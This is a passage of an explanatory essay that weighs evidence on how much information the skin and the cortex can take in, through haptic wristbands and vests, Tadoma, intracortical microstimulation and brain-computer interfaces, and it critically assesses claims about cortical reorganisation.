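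The experiment compared three ways of sending the same eight messages. In the first, a single motor buzzed at one of eight strengths. In the second, three motors buzzed together in one of eight arrangements. In the third, three neighbouring motors buzzed one after another, so the wearer felt a sweep across the skin in one of eight directions or paths. Each pattern lasted 45, 90 or 135 milliseconds. Participants had two minutes to feel the patterns, then completed 192 trials with each method, naming one pattern per trial. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

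A person who named every pattern correctly would receive 3 bits each time. The participants did better than chance even at 45 milliseconds, but averaged over the three durations they got only 0.69 bits from a sweep, 0.60 from a change in strength and 0.15 from an arrangement. Even a sweep therefore conveyed less than the 1 bit in a reliable yes-or-no answer. The arrangements did badly because the motors were only 2.5 centimetres apart, too close to tell apart on the skin of the back. Sweeps avoided this problem by spreading the signal over time, and they were the only patterns that became easier to recognise when they lasted longer.

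Novich and Eagleman then divided the information in a pattern by its duration to get a rate. They estimated that a single grid conveys at least 10 bits per second, about as much as an expert typist produces. The best participant received 1.10 to 1.65 bits from a 45-millisecond sweep, depending on the statistical correction, or 24 to 37 bits per second. That participant had worn the device before and was probably Novich or Eagleman, since nobody else in the group had more than minimal experience with it.

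Eagleman's wider claim depends on how much information the whole torso can receive. In a second experiment, 15 people felt two buzzes or sweeps at once and said whether they noticed one or two. When the two were 6 centimetres apart, they answered "two" more than 80% of the time. With that spacing, about 25 grids would fit on a torso, and at 10 bits per second each, they would deliver 250 bits per second. The researchers estimate that the sounds of spoken English need about 60. The rate for listening is lower, at about 13, but a device has to deliver the sounds before the brain can do any predicting. In theory, then, the torso could receive about four times as much information as speech requires.

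Nobody has sent 250 bits per second through a torso, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone could. The calculation assumes that patterns can follow one another with no gap, but participants felt each pattern alone, with a long pause before the next. Novich and Eagleman describe an older experiment in which people could identify vibration patterns lasting only 4 milliseconds when they came one at a time, which implies up to 830 bits per second by the same method. When the patterns came in sequence, even a sequence of two, the rate fell to about 5 bits per second. Another group measured patterns inside a train of pulses and got 5 bits per second at the fingertip and 7 at the wrist.

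Multiplying by 25 is also a guess, because 25 grids buzzing at once might mask one another or feel like a single large pattern. The spacing figure is also uncertain. Every trial in the second experiment contained two stimuli, so a participant who always answered "two" would have had a perfect score. The proportion of "two" answers did rise with distance, so spacing matters, but 6 centimetres may not be enough.

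Novich and Eagleman acknowledge most of this and say the true figure could be far lower or far higher. They argue that it could be higher because the participants had almost no practice. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Geldard trained several people until they were fully proficient in an alphabet of 45 vibrations. If they could have read each vibration in 45 milliseconds, they would have received about 120 bits per second. Novich and Eagleman also point out that people listening to speech don't consciously identify each burst of sound, so a test in which people name patterns might underestimate how much information they could use. That is possible, but finding out would take an experiment with a continuous stream and weeks of training.

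### What wristband wearers learn

Eagleman's company ran a longer trial with the wristband instead of the vest. Each of the wristband's four motors responds to a different band of sound frequencies. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants felt the vibration for an everyday sound and picked the sound from three options. The software drew these options at random from a list of 14 (Eagleman and Perrotta, 2023, *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*). Guessing would score 33%. The average participant scored 70% and the best 95%, and scores rose significantly over a month.

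So people did learn something. A perfect score would carry 1.58 bits per choice (log₂ 3). If errors fall evenly on the two wrong options, a score of 70% carries about 0.4 bits and a score of 95% about 1.25. An average wearer who got one such sound every second would receive about 0.4 bits per second. Even at that rate, a deaf person may find it well worth knowing that the doorbell has rung.

Words were harder. Participants felt two words in turn and said whether they were the same or different, so guessing would score 50%. They averaged 62%, or about 0.04 bits per answer, on pairs that differ in one sound, such as "house" and "mouse". On dissimilar pairs, such as "house" and "zip", they averaged 70%, or about 0.12 bits. The best participant scored 83% on the similar pairs and 100% on the dissimilar ones. Younger people tended to do better, but the researchers could not say whether the cause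 was more adaptable brains, more sensitive skin or more practice at computer games.

Eagleman told Bye that the steady day-to-day improvement proves the learning is unconscious, since conscious learning would come in sudden leaps of insight. This inference is weak because someone who consciously learned to recognise 14 sounds one by one would also improve gradually, and averaging over several people makes the improvement look even smoother.

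Some of the early success probably needed little learning. In proto.life's *The Wristband that Gives You Superpowers*, Eagleman says that 80% of wearers could tell a barking dog from a passing car or a slamming door almost at once. A bark comes in short bursts, while the sound of a passing car rises and fades, and anyone who knows that could match the rhythms to the sounds without learning a new code. He also describes an experiment, unpublished at the time, in which deaf people learned to recognise 50 words in about eight hours.

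Other vocabulary studies suggest slower progress. In the 1980s, researchers at Queen's University trained one person on a forearm device that presented low sound frequencies near the wrist and high ones near the elbow. The volunteer took about 80 hours to learn 250 words, at 2.7 words an hour for the first 150 and 3.9 an hour for the next 100. At the faster pace, 4,000 words would take about 1,000 hours, although the pace might well have kept rising. Seven people trained on 100 words for 12 days with Novich and Eagleman's vest, and by the end they recognised between 35% and 65% of the words.

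Kohler, Perrotta and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Sensory Boosting to Improve High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, built a newer wristband that detects only four consonants (s, t, z and k) and gives each its own motor, so the wearer has less to learn. The vibrations fill in these sounds, and the wearer hears the rest of the speech normally. Sixteen people, aged 69 on average, wore the wristband for six weeks and spent at least an hour a day listening to speech. Their scores on a questionnaire about difficulty following conversation improved from 40.3 to 27.9.

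That is a large gain, but 8.6 of the 12.4 points came in the first week, and the whole gain is based on the wearers' own ratings. Each person's earlier answers served as the baseline, nobody took a speech test, and wearers who hoped the device would help might have rated it generously. *Peer Review of “Cross-Modal Sensory Boosting to Improve High-Frequency Hearing Loss”* also raised concerns about self-report and placebo effects. The developers all worked for Neosensory, which sells the wristband.

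### What a control group adds

Cieśla, Wolak and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of training and using an audio-tactile sensory substitution device*, tested a device that vibrates against two fingertips, and included the control group that the wristband trials needed. They recruited 40 native Hebrew speakers with good English and played them English sentences that software had distorted to resemble hearing through a cochlear implant, against a background of other voices. In training that took 30 to 45 minutes, half the participants repeated 148 sentences from sound alone. The other half practised with the same kind of sentences while the low frequencies of each one vibrated against their fingertips.

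Both groups improved by 14 to 16 decibels, meaning that they could now understand half of what they heard against much louder noise. The group that trained with vibrations gained no more than the group that trained without them, so most of the improvement came from getting used to distorted speech. Without the control group, the improvement would have looked like adults learning to understand speech through their fingers.

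Vibration did help while it was on. Both before and after training, 70–80% of participants did better when the vibrations matched the sentence, by 4 to 6 decibels on average. Participants always took the sound-only test first, so part of this improvement may come from practice. But half of them then felt mismatched vibrations before matched ones, and scores were still worst in the mismatched condition. This suggests that the content of the vibration mattered, not just its presence.

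The benefit appeared before any training. Skin and ears both respond to vibration between roughly 50 and 700 hertz, and people often hear and feel the same thing at once, as when a phone rings and buzzes. The results fit an existing pairing between touch and speech at least as well as they fit Cieśla and colleagues' conclusion that adults can quickly form a new one.

### Speech through the forearm and the face

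A device can also convey speech one sound at a time. In *Identification of Words and Phrases Through a Phonemic-Based Haptic Display*, Reed, Tan and colleagues (2021) used vibrators around the forearm to give each of the 39 English consonants and vowels its own pattern. A wearer who has learned these patterns can in principle receive any word, whereas the volunteer at Queen's University had to learn each word separately.

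After about four hours of training, participants recognised roughly three-quarters of single words when there was no pause between sounds, and nearly nine in ten when there were pauses of 0.3 seconds. With a few more hours they could follow two-word phrases at an effective rate of about 30 to 35 words a minute. Dividing by 12 gives 2.5 to 3 bits per second. This is the best evidence that people can learn an arbitrary code on the skin and use it for language, and that they can do so in hours rather than months. However, the rate is only about a fifth of that of listening, and understanding two-word phrases is much less than following a conversation.

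Deafblind people have done much better without any electronics. In the Tadoma method, the listener lays a hand on the talker's face, with the thumb on the lips and the fingers spread over the cheek and neck, and feels the lips move, the vocal cords vibrate and the breath come out. Eagleman and Perrotta report that teachers have taught it to thousands of deafblind children, who came to understand language almost as well as people who can hear. Reed and her MIT colleague Nathaniel Durlach estimated that experienced users take in about 12 bits per second. Their estimate may count more of the redundancy in speech than the words-per-minute rule does. If so, the comparable figure is somewhat lower, but still of the same order as for listening.

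Tadoma is strong evidence that the skin can take in speech, but it doesn't show that a wristband could do the same. A hand on a speaker's face receives movement, pressure, airflow and vibration at many points, through some of the most sensitive skin on the body, and all of it comes from the mouth forming the words. Four motors on the wrist provide a small fraction of that input. Children also spent years learning Tadoma and had no easier way to follow speech.

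The ears are the other peripheral channel with spare capacity. Some devices turn camera images into sound so that blind people can hear what is in front of them. Stiles reports in a Caltech doctoral thesis that people need between a week and three months of training to use a substitution device of this general kind. Both blind people and blindfolded sighted people can learn to locate and identify objects and to judge depth, though Stiles calls the devices' value for rehabilitation "unfortunately limited". A new code for the ear also has to compete with the spoken descriptions that Zheng and Meister recommend.

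The table compares the skin's rates with those of reading and listening. Only the whole-torso figure far exceeds the rate for reading, and it is also the figure based least directly on measurement.

| Signal | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme display on the forearm | 2.5–3 | 30–35 words a minute, after several hours' training |
| Vibration at the fingertip or wrist | 5 or 7 | Patterns within a sequence |
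| One grid on the lower back | at least 10 | Single patterns, assuming no gap between them |
| Tadoma | about 12 | Estimate for experienced users |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Reading English | about 20 | 238 words a minute |
| Best participant, one grid | 24–37 | Single patterns, assuming no gap between them |
| Whole torso | 250 | One grid multiplied by 25; untested |

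### Stock prices, drones and robot arms

Speech is a demanding test, but it has an advantage over most data streams because a deaf wearer can check each vibration against the speaker's lips. Eagleman writes on his website that he wants a general framework for sending "any kinds of information to the brain", and in interviews he has mentioned stock prices, weather, tweets, and the pitch and yaw of a drone. Support for these uses varies widely.

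| Use | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stock prices and tweets | Prototypes, according to proto.life, which gives test scores for sounds and words but none for these |
| Drone pitch and yaw | Eagleman told proto.life that he could imagine it |
| Infrared light | Eagleman wore a sensor and found hidden cameras with it |
| Positions of people and obstacles | Unpublished test with one blind participant |
| Tilt of the body, for balance | Eagleman's wristband study was unpublished in 2023; a review of nine randomised trials found that substitution devices improved balance in neurological patients |
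| State of a robotic limb | Several small published experiments, some with a comparison condition |

In the test with obstacles, the vest also showed the participant which way to walk, and Eagleman and Perrotta write that he could use it immediately. They rightly present this as a success, but it provides little evidence about whether the brain can learn arbitrary signals, since a buzz on the left for something on the left is hardly arbitrary.

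Feedback from robotic limbs is the nearest published equivalent to drone telemetry. Pinardi, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of supplementary sensory feedback on the control and embodiment*, reviewed 11 experiments in which people controlled an extra robotic arm or finger and felt its state on their skin. In one, blindfolded participants felt vibrations on the leg that represented, in different trials, either the position of a robotic arm's tip or the turning forces in its joints. After about 30 minutes of training, they tracked the arm faster and more accurately when the vibrations represented position.

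Both signals described the same arm and reached the same patch of skin, but one was more useful. A later experiment found that real position signals also worked better than sham ones. Drone pitch and yaw are similar quantities, few in number and slow to change, so a pilot could probably learn to feel them. The gains are modest, though. In one study, stroke patients using a robotic finger preferred the vibration but performed no better with it. In six of the 11 experiments, participants could also see the robot.

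Stock prices are a different problem because a trader does not get the feedback a drone pilot gets. A pilot who feels the drone tilt can move the stick and feel it level out, which is the kind of feedback Eagleman himself says learning requires. A trader cannot make the market respond, and finds out late and unreliably whether a feeling about it was right.

### Whether the cortex changes jobs

Eagleman explains results like these by saying that the input to any region of cortex determines what that region does. Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, reject that explanation in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They re-examined the classic experiments on animals and patients and argued that in most cases the brain had strengthened existing connections and abilities, and no region had taken on a new function.

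Part of their argument concerns how researchers map the cortex. A map usually labels each patch with the body part that excites it most and ignores the rest. Suppose a patch responds with a strength of 10 to the hand and 2 to the face, so the map labels it "hand". If the person loses the hand, the patch's response to the hand drops to zero, its response to the face stays at 2, and the new map labels it "face". The patch responds to the face just as it did before, but the new label makes it look as though the face has taken over the hand's territory.

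Makin and Krakauer accept that the weaker response may then grow with use, but they deny that brain tissue can gain an entirely new capacity at any age. In 2025 Makin, Hunter Schone and colleagues tested the idea by scanning three people before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. When the participants tried to move their missing fingers, the brain's map of the hand looked much as it had before surgery, and the region for the lips had not spread into it. The study was small, and Makin had already argued for this view, but it compared each person's brain before and after amputation, while earlier studies had mostly compared amputees with other people.

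Researchers who defend large-scale reorganisation reply that adult amputees are a poor test, because someone who still feels a phantom hand and tries to move it keeps the hand region active. Their best evidence comes from people who have been blind since birth or early childhood. The visual cortex in these people responds to Braille and spoken language, and participants made mistakes reading Braille when experimenters disrupted this region with magnetic pulses. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, argued in 2017 that the cortex can therefore take on very different kinds of thinking early in life, depending on the input it receives.

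This is a serious reply, and the question of early blindness remains open. But it does little to support a claim about healthy adults. The ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process visual input had their surgery as newborns, whereas most people who might buy a wristband grew up with working eyes and ears.

Eagleman and Perrotta's own imaging evidence could mean either that training gives a brain area a new function or that it strengthens one the area already had. They report that after training with a device that turns camera images into tingling on the tongue, movement across the tongue activates an area of visual cortex that normally handles motion, in both sighted and blind people. A takeover is unlikely in sighted adults, because that area has processed visual motion for decades and continues to do so. It probably already responded to motion from touch to some degree, and training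 strengthened the response. Eagleman and Perrotta also cite a scan in which the wristband activated auditory areas, and describe the brain as recruiting "existing auditory processing areas", wording that Makin and Krakauer could accept.

Much of Eagleman's case holds without the idea of takeover. People do learn the forearm code, and Tadoma users do understand speech, whichever parts of the brain are involved. A sighted adult who reads print can learn Braille too. But without takeover, he loses his reason to expect that any data stream will work. If training mostly strengthens what is already there, an engineer cannot count on spare cortex reorganising itself around a wristband, and has to choose signals that touch already handles well, such as rhythm, movement across the skin and position in space.

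## Experiments that write signals into the cortex

Engineers who bypass the skin must still choose between a learned code and biomimetic stimulation. Researchers have tried both in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and limb position.

### How current becomes a touch

The usual method is intracortical microstimulation, which sends small pulses of electricity through electrodes inside the cortex. In the human experiments that Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues (2025) report in *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*, each participant had two chips implanted in the somatosensory cortex. Each chip measured 2.4 by 4 millimetres and could deliver current through 32 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long.

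In each pulse, current flows one way, for example at 80 microamps for 200 microseconds, then after a short gap flows back at half that strength for twice as long. The two phases carry equal charge, so no net charge builds up in the tissue. The participants felt one-second trains of these pulses, at up to 250 pulses per second.

The current makes cells near the electrode fire, but the engineer cannot choose which ones. Dadarlat (2014), in *Artificial Sensory Feedback for Neural Prostheses*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, San Francisco, describes two rival accounts. In one, a pulse activates a ball of tissue around the electrode tip, and in the other, it activates a sparse scatter of cells whose fibres pass nearby. In anaesthetised rats, one pulse caused a burst of firing for a millisecond or two, then about a tenth of a second in which the cells were hard to excite. Above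 about 40 pulses a second, each pulse produced at least one spike despite this inhibition, so faster trains give the engineer more control over when cells fire. The inhibition was shorter in rats that were awake and moving their whiskers.

People with spinal cord injuries feel electrical stimulation of the cortex as sensations on their own hands, even when the hand itself has no feeling. The location depends mainly on which electrode delivers the current, and it can stay the same for years. The sensations range from pressure to tingling or buzzing. A stronger current excites more tissue and feels stronger, and raising the pulse rate can also strengthen a sensation. One person, whose electrodes lay on the surface of the cortex, described the feeling as wind running down the hand, and it grew stronger when the rate rose from 75 to 100 pulses per second.

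Current can also replace touch in a task that requires memory. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* describes experiments in which Ranulfo Romo's group trained two macaques to compare two successive fluttering vibrations on a fingertip. The researchers then replaced the first vibration, or both, with trains of current pulses in the cells that respond to flutter. The monkeys could still remember the first signal and compare it with the second.

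### Monkeys that learned an arbitrary signal

Romo's group chose cells that already responded to flutter. Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes (2015) asked in *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* whether monkeys could learn a signal with no natural meaning. They wanted to replace proprioception, the sense that lets people know where their body parts are without looking.

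Dadarlat's thesis gives reasons for letting the brain learn to interpret the signals. A pulse excites whatever cells lie near the electrode, so nobody can replay a natural pattern of activity cell by cell. The problem is worst in regions that track limb position, where neighbouring cells respond to different things. Neuroscientists also only partly understand the natural code, and they cannot map it in a paralysed person by moving the limb and watching the cortex respond, because signals from the limb no longer reach the cortex. She adds that the map shifts after an injury, though Makin and Krakauer dispute this kind of reorganisation.

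The researchers trained two macaques to reach for a target they could not see. A mirror and a barrier hid the arm. The monkey put a fingertip on a starting point, received a cue about the target's location, and reached when signalled. The target was a circle 12 millimetres in radius, at least 40 millimetres from the starting point. A straight reach in a random direction would cross it at most about one time in ten.

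The cue came in two forms. One was a field of drifting dots whose motion showed the direction and distance from the hand to the target. The researchers could make this visual cue less reliable by having fewer dots move together. The other was a pattern of pulses across several electrodes in the somatosensory cortex, which changed continuously as the hand moved. The researchers had assigned each electrode a direction unrelated to what the cells around it normally did. In one monkey, those cells responded to touch on the shoulder, back, ear and side of the head.

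At first the monkeys always got both cues together. Over successive sessions the researchers weakened the dots, giving the monkeys more reason to attend to the stimulation. They then gave some trials with stimulation alone, starting with larger targets. The training, which Dadarlat describes as extensive, ran over many sessions, and one monkey completed roughly 900 trials in a session. By the end, both monkeys could reach the unseen target using only the pulses.

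The more demanding test was how the monkeys combined the two cues. Suppose cue 1 puts the target in direction x₁ and cue 2 puts it in direction x₂, and the variance of each estimate (how much it scatters from trial to trial) is σ₁² and σ₂². The combination with the least scatter weights each cue by the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The variance of the combined estimate is:

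σ² = 1 ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

For example, suppose the dots indicate a direction of 30 degrees, with a typical error of 10 degrees, and the stimulation indicates 45 degrees, with a typical error of 20 degrees. The inverse variances are 1/100 and 1/400, so vision gets 80% of the weight and stimulation 20%. The best estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 45 = 33 degrees, with a typical error of about 9 degrees, slightly better than vision alone. If the researchers weaken the dots until their typical error is 40 degrees, the weights swap and the best estimate becomes 42 degrees, with a typical error of about 18 degrees.

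The monkeys' reaches followed this rule. Their first movements scattered less with both cues than with either alone, by about as much as the formula predicts. One monkey also tended to set off in slightly different directions depending on which cue it had, so the researchers could see how much weight it gave to each. The other set off in nearly the same direction with either cue, so its weights fitted the rule but were only a weak test of it.

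Later experiments in the thesis supported the same conclusion. When the researchers shifted the stimulation so that it disagreed with the dots, the monkeys' reading of the pulses drifted towards the visual cue, which led to the reward. People recalibrate their natural senses in much the same way. When the researchers jittered the stimulation at random, the monkeys' estimates from it became less precise. Risso, Valle and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal integration of intraneural somatosensory feedback with visual information*, reported similar weighting with stimulation outside the cortex, in one person with a nerve implant.

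This implant experiment is good evidence for Eagleman's account of how a signal gains meaning. The pulses correlated with another sense, changed with the animal's own movements and led to a reward, which are the three things he says learning needs. Dadarlat's group based the experiment on a model in which correlation alone is enough, but did not test that, because reward was always present.

The experiment does not show that the cortex was a better place for the signal than the skin. The pulses conveyed two quantities, direction and distance. In Pinardi and colleagues' review, people who felt a robotic arm's position through the skin of the leg needed only about 30 minutes of training. That comparison favors the skin, because people can be told the code and monkeys have to discover it. A fair test would give the same people the same signal through both the cortex and the skin.

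### Copying the response to touch

Stimulation that resembles natural neural activity closely enough should need little or no practice, because the brain can process it with the machinery it already has. Nisky and Makin (2024) explain this reasoning in *A neurocognitive pathway for engineering artificial touch*, but they call the assumption "largely untested" and argue that designers should also consider signals that do not imitate nature. Still, they think imitation matters more the closer a device gets to the brain, because a cortical implant skips the skin and nerves that would normally convert and filter the signal.

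Hobbs and colleagues tested the assumption with three men who had injured their spinal cords 10 to 35 years before receiving implants. All three still had feeling at the base of the thumb, so the researchers could compare artificial touch with real touch. A machine pressed the skin there for one second. The participant then felt two trains of pulses on the hand and chose the one that felt more like the press. He did not know how the trains differed.

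In the linear train, the current rose and fell with the depth of the press. The biomimetic train imitated the response of the somatosensory cortex, which is strong when something first touches the skin and again at release, but much weaker in between. It ran at 80 microamps for the first and last fifth of a second and at 40 microamps the rest of the time. Before testing, each participant adjusted the linear train until it felt as strong as the biomimetic one, because otherwise he might have picked the train that matched the press in strength.

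| | One electrode | Four electrodes together |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tested | 28 electrodes in three men | 16 groups in two men |
| Biomimetic felt closer to the press | 32% | 75% |
| Linear felt closer | 11% | 0% |
| No reliable difference | 57% | 25% |
| Share of choices for biomimetic, median site | 59% | 71% |

With four electrodes, the biomimetic train also copied more of the natural response. All four electrodes were active at contact and release but only one in between, and the pulse rate fell from 200 to 100 a second during the press. The extra detail seems to have helped, although the researchers did not compare the two versions directly. The preference was the same on the first day of testing as on later days, as expected of a copied code. The biomimetic trains also needed less charge to produce the same felt strength. With four electrodes, they delivered 5.5 microcoulombs, compared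 with about 9 for the non-biomimetic trains.

Hobbs and colleagues asked participants which of two stimulation trains felt more like a press on the skin, so a preferred train could still feel strange. The participants may also have judged by timing more than by how the touch felt. One said that "the double bump" often matched the machine, and another said that the sensation had a clear start and stop, like the poke. A pattern with two sharp edges would match the timing of a press even if its middle felt nothing like pressure on the skin.

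There is better evidence that biomimetic stimulation, which imitates natural neural activity, helps people perform tasks. *The Next Frontier in Neuroprosthetics* (Tian, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Charles Greenspon's group in which people with spinal cord injuries judged how soft objects were. They made mistakes 7.5% of the time with biomimetic stimulation on several electrodes, and 25% with non-biomimetic stimulation on one. Because both the pattern and the number of electrodes changed, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

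An earlier study by Shelchkova and colleagues found that biomimetic feedback led to fewer failed attempts at moving objects, partly because it interfered less with the software that reads the user's intended movements. Stimulating the touch area also excites the motor cortex, which disrupts that software. A system that both reads and writes may therefore need patterns that copy natural touch signals, even if a user could learn any pattern equally well.

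Copying doesn't remove the need to learn. *Learning of Artificial Sensation Through Long-Term Home Use of a Sensory-Enabled Prosthesis* reports interviews with a man who used a prosthetic hand with artificial sensation at home. He described gaining skill during the study, and learned to judge the strength of his grip by the strength of the sensation. When the sensation began to fade as he put away dishes, he squeezed harder.

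### Edges, shapes and steps of strength

Most artificial touch feels like a spot of pressure, but researchers can combine spots. According to He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a group led by Giacomo Valle made people feel edges, movement across the skin, and simple shapes such as the letters T, L, C and O. The group stimulated the cortex through several electrodes at once or in sequence, so that the spots formed a line or traced a path. This method uses the cortex's existing map of the hand, as Novich and Eagleman's sweeps used its map of the back. Researchers have used similar sequences in the visual cortex to draw letters in points of light.

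Strength is the other thing a designer can vary. Psychologists measure it in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a subject can reliably detect. If the wearer can distinguish only six levels of pressure on a robot's fingertip, finer sensor readings don't help. The table gives the number of steps reported by He and colleagues and the information each signal would carry if the wearer could name every step without error.

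| What varies | Steps | Bits per signal, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 5–7 | 2.3–2.8 |
| Pulses per second, from 10 to 200 | 10–20 | 3.3–4.3 |
| Linear pattern | 8 | 3.0 |
| Biomimetic pattern | 11 | 3.5 |
| Biomimetic pattern, several electrodes | 19.5 | 4.3 |

The last three rows come from Greenspon's group. Copying the natural response makes the touch feel more real and also increases the number of steps people can tell apart. But each doubling of the number of steps adds only one bit, so going from 8 steps to 19.5 adds about 1.3 bits per signal.

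### A robotic arm that returns touch

*Neural Decoding for Intracortical Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes how Flesher and colleagues (2021) combined reading from the cortex with writing to it. Software reads signals from the motor cortex and uses them to move a robotic arm. Sensors in the robot's fingers measure the force of contact, and the system converts it into stimulation of the somatosensory cortex, so the user feels touch on his own hand as the robot grips.

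The participant had a spinal cord injury at the neck and first learned to use the arm by sight alone. With touch added, his score on a standard clinical test of arm function rose from 17 to 21, and he finished the tasks in less than half the time. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that both gains appeared within the first four sessions. He et al. give a larger figure, an 88% cut in completion time, with the time spent grasping halved. An 88% cut would make him more than eight times as fast, and a gain that large would not normally be described as twofold, so the smaller figure is safer.

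A twofold gain is large for a signal that carries so little information. It is hard to tell by eye or from a camera whether a robot's fingers have a firm hold on a block. A few bits of information about contact and pressure are enough to tell the user, who no longer has to hesitate. The benefit is closer to that of the driver's warning buzz than to the wide channel Musk describes. The result also comes from one participant, who always used the arm without touch first, so some of the improvement could be practice. But the participant was already trained on the arm, and four sessions is a short time for practice to halve the time taken, so touch probably accounts for most of the improvement.

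### Some patterns are harder to learn

Flesher's participant needed little training because he felt the sensations in the matching part of his own hand, while Dadarlat's monkeys needed a lot. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) investigated why brains learn some new arrangements quickly and others hardly at all. They studied the brain's output, using monkeys that moved a cursor with activity recorded from the motor cortex.

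For example, suppose two cells receive the same input, so their firing rates always rise and fall together. They might fire at 10 and 10 spikes a second, then 20 and 20, then 30 and 30. The monkey can easily control software that moves the cursor right when the total is high. If the engineer reverses it, so that a high total moves the cursor left, the monkey can adjust by using the same patterns for the opposite targets. But if the software responds to the difference between the two rates, the monkey has to produce something like 10 and 30, which the wiring between its cells makes difficult.

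The researchers recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes in each of two monkeys. Every day they first identified the patterns of joint activity that the cells naturally produced, which about ten dimensions were enough to describe. They call this set of patterns the intrinsic manifold. After the monkey had used a comfortable decoder (the software that turns neural activity into movement), the researchers switched to a new one. Some new decoders responded to patterns inside the manifold but linked them to different cursor movements, while others required patterns outside it.

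The monkeys regained most of their skill within hours in 42 sessions with the first kind of decoder, but learned little or nothing in 54 sessions with the other kind. When the original decoder returned, the monkeys that had adapted were briefly clumsy with it, a sign that they had learned something, while those that had failed to adapt were not. Sadtler and colleagues also checked that the two kinds of decoder disrupted performance equally at the start and that neither required larger changes from individual cells. In a release from NICHD, the US institute for child health, Patrick Sadtler compared the change to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand.

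This limit applies to learning within hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that training over several days might overcome it, and later work shows that it does. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review by Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), cites experiments in which monkeys produced patterns outside the manifold after multiple days of practice. So existing wiring determines how long a code takes to learn, with a new pattern taking days and a rearranged old one taking hours.

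Stability seems to matter as much as time. Orsborn and Carmena (2013), in *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*, describe monkeys that used the same fixed decoder every day. They became skilled, recalled the skill quickly each morning, and one learned a second decoder without losing the first. When the researchers changed the decoder daily, the monkeys did not develop a stable skill. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* reports a similar result from scalp recordings in people. Their brain activity adapted to fixed software, even a version built on a biologically unnatural model, but not to software that kept refitting itself to them. Updating a decoder every day to help the user may therefore prevent the user from learning it.

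Sadtler's result concerns patterns the brain has to produce, whereas stimulation imposes patterns from outside. A train of pulses through a cluster of electrodes probably creates joint activity that no touch has ever caused. Nobody has measured whether a similar limit applies to the other regions that have to interpret this activity. The long training of Dadarlat's monkeys suggests that it might, and such a limit would also explain the quick success of biomimetic trains. Neither finding is proof, because the experiments differed in species, task and instruction.

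These findings weaken one of the arguments for using the skin. Brains can learn unfamiliar signals, as Eagleman says, through electrodes as well as through the skin. Practice also improves output from implants. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a paralysed man who typed by attempting finger movements that an implant decoded. His speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, although the decoder's design and accuracy did not change, so most of the gain must have come from him. Since brains can learn to use both routes, the case for the wristband has to rest on its low cost, its safety and how much information it can carry.

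### How many signals a second

Calculating the information rate of cortical stimulation in bits per second requires knowing how many signals a person can identify and how quickly one can follow another. Counting the steps in the table above overestimates the number of identifiable signals, because researchers usually find these steps by presenting two signals and asking which is stronger. Recognising a single signal with nothing to compare it to is much harder. Novich and Eagleman's participants got only a fifth of the information that eight perfectly recognised vibration strengths would carry.

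If a person could name all 19.5 steps, which is a generous assumption, and felt one train per second, the train length that Hobbs and colleagues used, they would receive 4.3 bits per second. If they could also tell which of five fingers the touch was on, location would add 2.3 bits, for a total of 6.6. If recognition lost as much information as it did with vibrations on the back, the total would be about 1.3. All of these figures assume that people don't confuse successive signals, but vibration on the skin became far less informative when patterns came in sequence.

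*Discriminability of Single and Multichannel Intracortical Microstimulation within Somatosensory Cortex* (Overstreet, Hellman and colleagues, 2016) suggests that a monkey can struggle to tell which electrode is being stimulated. On each trial, the researchers stimulated one electrode for a second, and the monkey had to report whether the site had changed since the previous trial. It beat chance in only 7 of 22 sessions with two electrodes and 2 of 9 with three. The electrodes were on average 5 millimetres apart, typically at sites for the index finger, the thumb and the face, so the sensations should have been in quite different places. When the researchers used three electrodes at once to represent the direction in which a sensor was sliding, the monkey reliably recognised only repeats of the same pattern.

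That result probably underestimates what an implant could do. The researchers put the electrodes in new positions every day, so the monkey had to learn new sensations each time. They also did not adjust the current to make each site equally easy to feel. People with permanent implants can say where on the hand they feel a touch. But the monkey made few errors with pictures and sounds in the same task, which suggests that it understood the rules and found the stimulation hard to interpret.

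The data are not enough to estimate reliably how many distinguishable signals per second the cortex can take in. The human tests used roughly one signal at a time, each carrying a few bits at best. Researchers chose one-second trains to match a mechanical press and earlier studies, not because shorter ones had failed. The figure of 2.5 to 3 bits per second for the forearm phoneme display is more reliable because its wearers identified running words. A comparable test of the cortex would send an implanted person a rapid, unpredictable sequence of touches and count how many the person identified correctly.

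## Cochlear, retinal and visual-cortex implants in patients

Implants test Eagleman's claim harder than laboratory tasks can, because patients depend on them every day for years. In *Can we create new senses for humans?*, Eagleman (2023) pointed out that hundreds of thousands of people already have artificial hearing or vision. He said the brain "figures out how to use the signals just fine," although many scientists had expected these devices to fail twenty-five years earlier.

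Nearly all of those people have cochlear implants, which restore some hearing. Only about 300 received the Argus II, the first retinal implant to reach the market. The two groups have had very different results, in large part because the devices differ in how much of the neural code they copy.

### How a few electrodes stand in for thousands of hair cells

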